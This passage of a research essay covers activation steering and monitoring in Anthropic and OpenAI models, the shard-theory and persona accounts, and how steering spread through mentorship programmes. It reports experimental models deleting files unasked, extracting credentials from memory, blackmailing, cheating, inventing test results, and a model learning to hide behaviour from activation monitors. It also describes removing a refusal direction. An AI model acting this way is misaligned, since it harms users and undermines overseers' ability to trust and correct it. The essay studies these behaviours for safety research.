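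Anthropic fixed some of the problems that this monitoring found but never used the features' activity directly as a training signal. Penalising a feature for being active could teach a model to suppress the feature while continuing the behaviour, which would make the monitor useless. The company used the same monitoring procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

### When calm makes a model careless

Anthropic also used steering to study destructive actions by Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question. The researchers took transcripts of internal coding sessions, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

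Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

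In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards calm had reduced blackmail and cheating. The two experiments used different models and tested different behaviours, so the results don't conflict. Calm may make a model safer under pressure but less careful when it is about to delete a colleague's work. The results suggest that a developer who turned up calm as a general safety measure might get fewer threats but more flattery and more careless deletions.

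Steering with features for bad behaviour was no easier to interpret. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a task and tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code made it less likely to try this, but so did adding the feature. The transcripts point to two different mechanisms, although the same effect in both directions would usually suggest that steering had disrupted the model more generally. The model attempted the task by ordinary means when the feature was subtracted, but often declared the task unsafe and refused when it was added.

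Anthropic believes that such features represent both an action and the idea that it is wrong. Weak steering can evoke the action, while stronger steering also triggers refusal. Consistent with this, the ten emotion vectors closest to the unsafe-code feature all represented negative, agitated emotions, though the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. A monitor that treats high activity in this feature as dangerous could therefore flag a model that is about to refuse.

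The researchers had less success explaining what post-training had changed. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions became more common, while destructive actions became slightly less common. But the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, so the researchers could learn little from a rise or fall in its activity. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded much the same behaviour. This is a serious limitation for model diffing, which is easiest to interpret when a feature's effect stays the same after training.

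### Monitoring and control after release

Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring emotion vectors while people use a model, so that a surge in the desperation vector could trigger closer checks or human review. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), calls monitoring a "potential application". OpenAI had likewise proposed using its persona latents as an early warning.

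Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested whether the model could carry out harmful tasks unnoticed, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor and giving it the same prompt the company uses to monitor its own staff's use of AI agents. The monitor reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning. This is an example of text-based monitoring in actual use, though it doesn't rule out another monitor that reads activations.

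The same card describes reading activations before release with a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and describes it in words. These descriptions can be wrong, as a feature's label can. A Claude-based investigator used the tool to look for places where an early version of the model seemed to represent something it hadn't written. In one coding conversation, the model claimed that its new strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. According to the descriptions at those tokens, the model had never run the test and was inventing the story.

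For control, Fable 5.1 has classifiers that can end a conversation or hand it over to a less capable Claude model. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt also improved the model's handling of harmful requests. It is unclear from the card whether any of the classifiers read activations, but ending a conversation or switching models isn't steering either way. Golden Gate Claude is still the clear example of steering in a publicly available model.

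### Results that outsiders can't repeat

Anthropic's experiments show that steering can change the behaviour of advanced proprietary models, including in long tool-use tasks that small chat models couldn't complete. But nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments. Researchers could test the published method for emotion vectors on an open model, but that wouldn't test the figures for Claude.

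Anthropic also decides which experiments to run and which to publish. The Mythos Preview card presents a few of the many transcripts that the monitoring flagged. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers set the steering strengths by hand, looking for values that had visible effects without garbling the text, and they call for more systematic methods. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, though outside groups also test the models.

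Many of the results, including the blackmail rates, the destructive actions and the descriptions of Mythos 5.1's activations, come from versions that the company never released. Early versions tend to misbehave more, which makes misbehaviour easier to study, but steering may affect the released version differently. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, an early version was more sensitive to steering than the final one.

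Claude also does much of the reviewing, which could bias the results in its favour. Anthropic tested for this by asking Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behaviour. The model was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had produced them. An error of that size would rarely change a verdict, but the test didn't measure whether a Claude investigator overlooks problems in another Claude model's activations. The people who check the investigator's findings see only what it has flagged.

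## Simulated characters rather than shards: the labs' vocabulary

OpenAI and Anthropic describe most of what they steer as features, traits or personas. Alex Turner, the first author on Activation Addition, already called the influences inside a trained network "shards". He and Quintin Pope had published shard theory in 2022, the year before Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL. If the labs reframed steering, they adopted the method but replaced an account based on shards with one based on simulated characters.

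### Shards come from reinforcement

In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) asked how people come to care about particular things. They studied people because they are the only known case of general intelligence with human values. They proposed that reinforcement builds many separate influences on decisions, which they called shards, and that each shard becomes active in certain contexts.

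*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. This activates the person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

Several shards can be active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans, so a shard that formed through drinking juice bids for plans that have led to juice before. The person's behavior depends on all the bids together. On this account, someone can have conflicting values without any single goal that ranks them.

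Shard theory was also meant to apply to AI. In a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced it as a perspective focused on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a research programme on how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns, in both people and reinforcement-learning systems.

The original essay didn't explain how to find a shard in a network. One reader thought the idea broadly correct but wanted a mathematical definition that would produce specific predictions. The reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes during training. In his next project, Turner studied the inside of a network small enough to make such questions manageable.

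### A maze-solving network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, with Turner as last author, studied an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters and was trained entirely by reinforcement learning. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

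The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. A simple statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, so the model made over a third fewer errors.

One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still helped with prediction after the researchers had accounted for the number of steps. Straight-line distance should not affect an agent whose only concern is the length of its route. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. This is close to what shard theory suggests, since the same rewards seem to have produced two goals whose influence depends on the context.

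The researchers then looked at activations about halfway through the network, where 128 channels each form a 16-by-16 grid. In 11 of the channels, the high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

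Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. Sometimes the network did not go there, just as it sometimes did not go to real cheese, and it was harder to steer towards places far from the route to the top-right corner.

To compare targets at different distances, Mini and colleagues used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path:

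path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. The difference compounds because it applies to every step. On a ten-step path with exactly these scores, the chance of following the whole path would be about 1.3% with one channel and 2.6% with 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

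The researchers also made steering vectors by subtracting activations from different runs. The "cheese vector" is

(activations with cheese in the maze) − (activations for the same maze without it)

The vector comes from a contrast pair of two mazes instead of two texts. Subtracting it while the network runs makes the network act much as if the cheese weren't there. Mini and colleagues describe this kind of control as using the network's "internal motivational API", meaning controls that training has already built.

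The result may occur because subtracting the vector weakens the network's tendency to seek cheese, or because it removes the information that cheese is present. In terms of shard theory, the first would weaken a shard and the second would remove the context that activates it. Since the 11 channels mostly carry the cheese's position, the second explanation is at least as plausible. The same ambiguity affects language models, where a vector for danger might make a model more cautious or make it represent an ordinary request as dangerous.

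### Characters come from prediction

The simulator view starts with pre-training instead of reinforcement. A model that learns to predict text has to predict what very different people would write. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus therefore distinguished the model, which janus called a simulator, from the characters in the text it produces. The same year, Jacob Andreas argued that language models can represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose writing they predict. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's apparent wishes as role-play.

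In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued it by having David write a lukewarm recommendation. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it didn't need any ambition of its own.

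According to shard theory, rewards build a disposition into the network, whereas in the simulator view the disposition belongs to a character of a kind the model learned about from text. Both could be partly right about a modern chatbot, because its training includes both prediction and reinforcement.

### What each view predicts when steering adds a direction

Neither view gives a formula for a steering vector's effect, but they lead to different expectations. If a vector strengthens one shard, the other shards should still compete with it, and the effect should depend on whether the situation resembles those in which training rewarded the behaviour. If a vector instead brings out a character, traits that usually go together in people or fiction should change together, including some that the researcher did not target.

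Several of the labs' results fit the second expectation. OpenAI's toxic persona latent brought out both criminal advice and a wish for control over people. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it claimed a human birthplace. A switch to a human character would explain that claim, but a weaker tendency to be helpful wouldn't.

Other results look more like competition within the model. When Anthropic turned up the hatred feature, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote racist text and condemned it. Anthropic also thinks that the unsafe-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview can lead to either the unsafe action or a refusal, depending on its strength. One might expect both patterns if training had built one influence towards writing harmful text and a separate one towards refusing to write it.

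The simulated-character view and the shard view can each explain the other's best examples. A simulator could write a character with a guilty conscience, and rewards could link traits that often appeared together in training. A steering result is therefore weak evidence for either view unless the researchers also know where the direction came from.

The study of Apertus-8B provides some of that information. Vectors taken from early in pre-training, before anyone had rewarded an answer, could make the finished chat model ruder or more sycophantic. This favours the simulator view for those two traits. A fuller test would train copies of one base model with different rewards and compare how the same vector affects each copy. Shard theory would predict that the effects follow the history of rewards, while the simulator view would predict that they mostly follow associations in the pre-training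 text.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic call it

Wang and colleagues call OpenAI's latent #10 a "persona feature" because of its "consistent relationship with a specific type of character". The name is based on the texts that activate the latent and the effect of steering with it, not on a theory of how training formed it.

They trace the terms "persona" and "feature" to different research. For "persona", they cite 2024 work by Joshi and colleagues, who proposed that a model's truthfulness depends on a mixture of personas it has inferred from its training text. Fine-tuning a model on some facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones, which is a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment. They trace "feature" through SAEs to 1997 research on sparse coding, and discuss steering vectors separately.

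In a February 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". They think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the model that produces this character, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader might discuss what David wants in the story about the job.

The word "shard" doesn't appear in the post or in the main text of OpenAI's paper. Marks and colleagues say their ideas aren't original and name Andreas, janus, Shanahan and several others as precursors, but they list nothing from the shard theory series. Their citations show which tradition they wanted to credit, but not that they considered shard theory and rejected it.

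### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues develop the simulator view into a more specific account of training called the persona selection model. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one kind of persona, the Assistant. They recommend predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

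They describe post-training as updating a probability distribution over possible Assistants. In symbols, for each training example,

P(persona | example) ∝ P(example | persona) × P(persona)

The last term is the persona's probability before training on the example, and the middle term is the chance that the persona would have given that answer. Rescaling the result makes the probabilities add up to 1.

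A hypothetical example shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose there are only three possible Assistants, and the training examples contain insecure code that nobody asked for.

| Persona | Probability before training | Chance of writing the code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 39% | 3% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 72% |

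The malicious persona was the least likely at first, but it explains the examples best. If it becomes the most likely persona for the Assistant, the model will also behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code.

The same calculation explains why inoculation prompting can help. If the user has asked for insecure code, all three personas are about equally likely to write it, so training on it barely changes their probabilities. Real fine-tuning is more complicated, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to claim that fine-tuning only updates such a distribution.

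Their evidence includes other cases of surprising generalisation. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also claimed that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Another model learned that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and then did so itself when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of this.

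Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that seems to come from human writing or science fiction. When explaining why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, the model went on to describe the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories and arguments about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had encouraged that goal.

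Steering with features that represent a trait in human characters can also produce that trait in the Assistant, which suggests that the model uses the same representation for both. Marks and colleagues cite the sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Templeton and colleagues did not describe a clamping result for sarcasm. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate amount of evidence for reuse.

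Some model mistakes don't look like those of any human character. Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8, then immediately affirmed it. Strings of nonsense text can also make some models answer harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that these are failed attempts to simulate a coherent Assistant. That explanation is reasonable for the arithmetic error, but it makes the theory that models simulate characters harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could count as a failed simulation.

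### Agency outside the Assistant

The persona selection model leaves open whether all of a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that uses the Assistant as a mask. The language model might also simulate an actor who plays the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful AI is later corrupted.

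One intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different persona. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention even if none of the personas wanted it.

Such a mechanism could make a model deceptive without a deceptive persona. In another of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case Bob's denial would be sincere even though the model has the information.

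This matters for steering because a vector for lying might reveal or suppress the dishonest Alice but not the switch to Bob. A commenter on the post suggested training a probe on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects the switch.

The switching mechanism is also the part of the persona selection model that most resembles a shard, because reinforcement forms it, a context activates it, and it affects decisions without being a character. Marks and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their account allows for something like shards alongside personas.

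They also tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own answers. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks, then let the model continue the user's message. In one version, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

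A model that was only simulating users would have no reason to favour the task that Claude prefers. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the Assistant says. This could mean that the model has preferences of its own, that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or that the model now expects events to turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

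### Objections to persona explanations

A commenter on the post objected that the persona selection model could explain opposite results equally well. Many programmers write insecure code through ignorance, and few out of malice. If training on insecure code had produced a careless but well-meaning model, the commenter argued, supporters would have counted that as evidence too. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing.

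One author replied that the training examples looked much worse than ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them included an unrequested command that gives everyone full access to a file. He added that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning, to see whether malice becomes more likely.

The invented example shows what each side gets right. Suppose malicious and careless programmers each have a 10% chance of writing the code. After one example, the probability of the malicious persona still rises from 1% to about 5%, as the author's reply would suggest. But no number of further examples can raise it above 10%, because the careless persona remains nine times as likely. This version would therefore fit a small increase in malice, but not a model that was usually malicious. To make a real prediction, someone would have to estimate these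 probabilities before the experiment.

The commenter conceded that the archaic bird names were harder to explain away. The author said that emergent misalignment had helped convince him of the persona view, so he hadn't gone looking for evidence to fit it. A prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence than either point, but the bird result suggests that the theory can't explain every outcome equally well.

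Another objection was that talk of an Assistant persona would become increasingly misleading as reinforcement learning distorted a chatbot's original character. The commenter who raised it pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which extensive training on long tasks gradually has this effect. In the scenario, the model first gathers information or resources because this helps it do its job. Reinforcement favours the habit even when the model no longer reasons about why it is useful, so gathering them becomes a goal in itself.

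That mechanism is close to shard theory, and the scenario cites Turner's later writing on how models might come to seek power for its own sake. One of the post's authors asked whether the result would descend from the Assistant but no longer resemble any character in the pre-training text, much as a bat's wing and a whale's flipper descend from the same limb, and the commenter agreed. The two sides may disagree here more about when "persona" stops being a useful word than about how training works.

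Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce goals without characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They also expect that much more post-training could weaken their account, but they hadn't found it less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. This is an impression, since they don't report measuring how well the account predicted behaviour before and after the increase.

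A third commenter doubted that pre-training text contained anything like some of GPT-4o's unhealthy relationships with users, and suggested that the model had learned to form them through training that rewarded engagement. If so, searching for the character responsible might miss this cause.

### Did the labs reframe shard theory?

One reason to say the labs reframed activation steering is that they use the same arithmetic under new names. They add a direction to an activation, as Turner and colleagues did, but call the direction a persona vector or a persona feature. Someone who knew only the new names might not recognise the old method. OpenAI's persona latent also resembles a shard in one respect, because it becomes active in certain contexts and influences what the model does.

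But the labs could have reframed the method only if it had come to them in terms of shards. The maze paper, which has the closest connection to shard theory, uses the phrase "context-dependent goals" in its abstract and introduction and doesn't mention shards there. Panickssery and colleagues wrote about steering "behaviours". By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their persona work, a researcher could learn to steer a model without encountering shard theory.

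The labs' vocabulary also has older sources. Anthropic's term "features" comes from its research on SAEs and, before that, from sparse coding. The idea of the Assistant as a role is older than both shard theory and Activation Addition. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned a base model into a basic assistant by showing it 14 conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The model continued the pattern without any steering, which is easy to describe as playing a part.

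"Shard" would also have been a poor name for what OpenAI found, because it would have implied that the important representations came from reinforcement. Wang and colleagues expected them to form during pre-training.

There were also practical reasons to avoid the term "shard". No standard procedure identifies a shard, whereas a researcher can identify a feature by training an SAE. One reviewer of the original essay complained that most of its true claims had appeared elsewhere, particularly in neuroscience, and that new terms made the existing research harder to find. "Persona" is also imprecise, and Marks and colleagues list what exactly a persona is among the open questions. But the word is familiar, and it suggests experiments that people can run by writing prompts.

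The labs described steering in the language of simulated characters, and Marks and colleagues say where that language comes from. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the labs translated an account based on shards into that language.

### How the words affected the experiments

Vocabulary could still matter if it led researchers to run some experiments and neglect others. The Assistant Axis is the clearest example. Lu and colleagues had to be thinking in terms of characters to collect 275 of them and ask which was closest to the Assistant. Someone looking for shards would more likely have collected situations in which training had rewarded conflicting behaviours.

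OpenAI's discovery of latent #10 depended less on the word "persona", since model diffing would have found the latent whatever the researchers later called it. The persona idea seems to have mattered more in their follow-up tests on jailbreaks and on o3-mini's reasoning.

Persona vectors fall somewhere in between. CAA had already produced vectors for two of the same traits without mentioning personas. But researchers who think of these traits as parts of a character have a reason to check whether training on wrong maths answers also makes a model more evil, a test they might not have run if they had thought of each behaviour separately.

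The maze researchers instead put two goals in conflict, measured which features of the maze affected which goal the agent pursued, and looked for the activations responsible. A similar study of a chatbot might put helpfulness and honesty in conflict, vary the details of the request, and check whether the chatbot favors each one in situations like those where training rewarded it.

The labs have done parts of this without using shard theory's vocabulary. OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers and found that its behaviour changed in other areas. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's training data for examples that had rewarded its misbehaviour, which is the kind of evidence a shard theorist would look for first.

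## Mentorship programmes, hiring and citations

Author lists, acknowledgements and citations are better evidence of how steering reached the labs than the labs' vocabulary is. Several of them connect the early experiments on open models with people who worked at or later joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many of these connections came through mentorship programmes, which pair newcomers with established researchers.

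### How the programmes work

The programme that comes up most often is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an independent charity that offers people paid research on AI safety under a mentor. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. They usually work in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks, and many continue for another 6 to 12 months with further funding.

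MATS had 60 scholars working with 15 mentors in summer 2023, according to *Nina Panickssery*, its profile of the CAA paper's first author. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer. The current cohort, which MATS scheduled to start on 28 September, has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Mentors typically meet their fellows for an hour or two a week and answer messages in between. At MATS, a research manager also helps each project progress. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, mentors and scholars typically chose the project's topic together in winter 2024–25. Some mentors now assign it.

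In one large group of mentors, the topics come mostly from the mentors' employers. Anthropic opens the programme with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. The fellows try some of them out for about a week and then submit their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project is its main mentor and makes the key decisions. An idea can therefore start inside a lab and be published by a fellow who doesn't work there. MATS says fellows in this group often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

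Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal study, has worked with about 60 MATS scholars. The DMANET mailing list announcement *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online trial for about 32 candidates, only some of whom continue to the full programme.

Anthropic also runs its own programme, Anthropic Fellows, whose participants do research for publication. A project can belong to both programmes.

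Neither programme leads automatically to a job at a frontier lab. MATS reported that, of the scholars who stayed on after one 2024 cohort, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but a third were doing independent research. Among the people mentored by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein joined the company, while Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland now run their own research organisations. These four examples come from MATS's testimonials, so they aren't a representative sample.

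### An Anthropic mentor for contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, worked on CAA in the summer 2023 cohort with Hubinger as her mentor. According to MATS, she joined Anthropic after the programme. Hubinger probably worked at Anthropic by then. MATS's testimonials list him as a research fellow at MIRI, a non-profit institute, when he mentored Treutlein in summer 2022, and at Anthropic the following winter.

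A version of the CAA paper from before Panickssery changed her name lists her, Hubinger and Meg Tong under Anthropic, Nick Gabrieli under Harvard, Julian Schulz under the University of Göttingen and Turner under CHAI. Panickssery began as a scholar, according to MATS's account of her career, so the affiliations alone could mislead a reader into thinking that Anthropic staff started CAA.

Tong seems to have been a MATS fellow too. MATS lists a 2023 paper on sycophancy among its fellows' research and names her as the fellow involved. Her co-authors include Amanda Askell of Anthropic.

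Turner's part in the CAA paper matters most for the claim about borrowing. He had helped invent Activation Addition, and he worked on this paper with Anthropic researchers before the company published its Claude 3 Sonnet experiments in May 2024. Panickssery and colleagues describe their technique as similar to Activation Addition and explain what they changed. At least three people at Anthropic therefore knew the method first-hand.

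But the CAA project's mentor came from Anthropic, as did the questions for five of the seven behaviours. Turner and his earlier co-authors supplied the idea of adding a difference between activations. People inside and outside the company worked on CAA together, so it is hard to describe it as a method that outsiders developed and a lab then picked up.

### From the refusal study to Anthropic's fellows

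Arditi and colleagues published an unusually clear account of who did what in the refusal study. Panickssery first proposed looking for a linear refusal direction. She then mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in another programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), where they began by studying refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. Arditi and Aaquib Syed continued the work in MATS, with Nanda as the main supervisor. Arditi discovered that removing a single direction stops a model from refusing.

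When the paper appeared in June 2024, Arditi listed himself as independent. The Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, both non-profits, had funded his work. Panickssery was at Anthropic, and Wes Gurnee, who advised on the experiments, was at MIT. Nanda gave no affiliation, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him at Google DeepMind in January 2025. The paper's idea came from someone who had gone through MATS and joined a lab, and an independent researcher did much of the work.

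Arditi later became an Anthropic fellow, as did Runjin Chen. Together they studied misaligned persona features and ran the follow-up experiments on preventative steering. Anthropic says its fellows led the original research on persona vectors, but its summary doesn't name them. Arditi and Chen were probably among them, since they ran the follow-up. Anthropic credits both MATS and its own fellowship for the Assistant Axis.

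Arditi's work best supports the claim that mentorship programmes brought steering into a lab. He had computed refusal vectors by the same subtraction that produces persona vectors, and he then worked on persona features under Anthropic's programme.

The fellows can't have introduced Anthropic to steering or to the subtraction, though, because Anthropic had published its comparison of features and steering vectors made by subtraction in May 2024, a month before the refusal paper appeared and more than a year before the one on persona vectors. They may have brought the idea of applying the subtraction to a long list of character traits, or Anthropic's own researchers may have suggested it to them.

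Panickssery is a more plausible source for the earlier work, because she was at Anthropic by June 2024. But her working there doesn't show that she influenced the comparison.

### The people behind OpenAI's persona features

Alex Makelov, one of the six core contributors to OpenAI's persona paper, had probably been through MATS, although all nine authors give OpenAI as their affiliation. Aleksandar Makelov was in the programme, then called SERI MATS, in 2023, when he wrote about the risks of changing activations along a single direction. On his website, Makelov says that he finished the programme under Nanda, and he lists a 2024 workshop paper on steering with SAEs.

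The website doesn't mention OpenAI, so the identification depends on indirect evidence. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) cites closely related work by Makelov and the same two co-authors, using both "Alex" and "Aleksandar" as Makelov's first name. Makelov had also published with G. Leclerc and H. Salman, and Wang and colleagues thank Guillaume Leclerc and Hadi Salman for technical advice and infrastructure.

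If this is the same person, he brought relevant experience. In the 2023 paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the researchers took the part of an activation that lies along one direction and replaced it with the value from another text. They showed that this can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Such a direction can be built from two others:

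v = (u + w) / √2

Here u and w are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation along u differs between the two texts but has no effect on later layers. The activation along w can affect the output, but it is normally the same for both texts. Copying the value along v carries the difference from u into w, so the output changes and v looks like a direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this illusion than the inside of a layer. Their warning is relevant to any experiment that infers what a direction means from the effect of changing it. They also cite Turner and colleagues' work, so Makelov knew about Activation Addition by November 2023.

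Two more of the persona paper's authors have links to MATS. MATS has a profile of Dan Mossing, who leads OpenAI's interpretability team and was the paper's contact author. It also profiles an OpenAI interpretability researcher called Tom, almost certainly Tom Dupré la Tour, in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. The profiles are undated, and the two men may have started mentoring only after the persona research, in which case they would have been taking OpenAI's methods to MATS.

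The labs also had contact outside mentorship programmes. Wang and colleagues thank Hubinger and Jack Lindsey for feedback on their work. Sharkey and colleagues list Lindsey's affiliation as Anthropic.

### Turner at Google DeepMind

Hiring is easiest to trace in Turner's case. He was at CHAI when he worked on CAA, and later took steering to Google DeepMind. He and Kurzeja tried steering Gemini there and gave it up.

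His move shows that a lab can acquire a method by hiring someone and still decide not to use it. We can learn little from it about Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that later described steering in terms of personas.

MATS has a stream called Team Shard, named after Turner's other idea, shard theory. According to MATS, its members include Alex Cloud, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. His listed interests are ways of training a model to have a safer internal structure, not persona vectors. But his membership suggests that shard theory's absence from Anthropic's persona papers can't be because nobody there has heard of it.

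### What the labs cited

The table lists the programmes, affiliations and citations for the main projects. The entries for the two Anthropic projects are based on the company's summaries, which are written for general readers and don't list authors.

| Work | Date | Programme | Affiliations | Steering work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, CAA | 2023 | MATS | Anthropic (three authors), Harvard, Göttingen, CHAI | Turner, Li, Zou |
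| Arditi and colleagues, refusal | June 2024 | SPAR, MATS | Independent, ETH Zürich (two authors), Maryland, Anthropic, MIT; none for Nanda | Turner, Panickssery, Li, Zou, Templeton |
| Wang and colleagues, persona features | June 2025 | None named | OpenAI (all nine authors) | Turner, Panickssery, Zou, Arditi, Templeton |
| Anthropic, persona vectors | August 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Not given in the summary | "prior research in the field" |
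| Dupre la Tour and Mossing, attribution | December 2025 | None named | OpenAI | Panickssery |
| Anthropic, Assistant Axis | January 2026 | MATS, Anthropic Fellows | Not given in the summary | None in the summary |

OpenAI openly credited earlier steering research. Wang and colleagues cite Turner's paper and Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs when they describe adding a latent's direction. In a separate passage, they discuss Panickssery, Zou and Arditi and write that work on steering vectors and related interventions "guided our approach" to turning latents into experiments. The December post cites only Panickssery for steering, but it is a short post that needed only one reference. The single citation doesn't imply that OpenAI had just discovered CAA or had stopped crediting Turner.

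Wang and colleagues also report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler representation engineering approaches. This suggests that they tried something closer to the original methods first and chose SAE latents for practical reasons.

Some of the research OpenAI built on came from Anthropic rather than from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work led by Trenton Bricken and by Lindsey for the idea of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The coding requests in OpenAI's insecure-code experiments also came from Anthropic's work. Hubinger and colleagues published the original data in 2024, Betley and colleagues adapted it for their study of emergent misalignment, and OpenAI wrote new answers to the same requests.

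Anthropic's summary of persona vectors is vaguer about its sources, but a summary for general readers doesn't need a list of references. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues presented their experiments on Claude as an extension of earlier work on activation steering. Little here suggests that either company tried to hide where the method came from.

### Contact is not the same as transfer

Citations show that researchers knew of a work by the time they published, but not how they first learned of it. A researcher at OpenAI could have read Turner and colleagues' 2023 paper and tried the method on the company's models without meeting a MATS scholar.

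The companies could also reach steering through their own work on SAEs, since changing a feature's strength is an obvious way to test its label. Anthropic was already doing this in a small model in 2023. Wang and colleagues thank Leo Gao, whose 2024 work on SAEs they cite, for technical advice and infrastructure. Both companies would probably have tried something like steering even if nobody from MATS had joined them, though perhaps later or in a different form.

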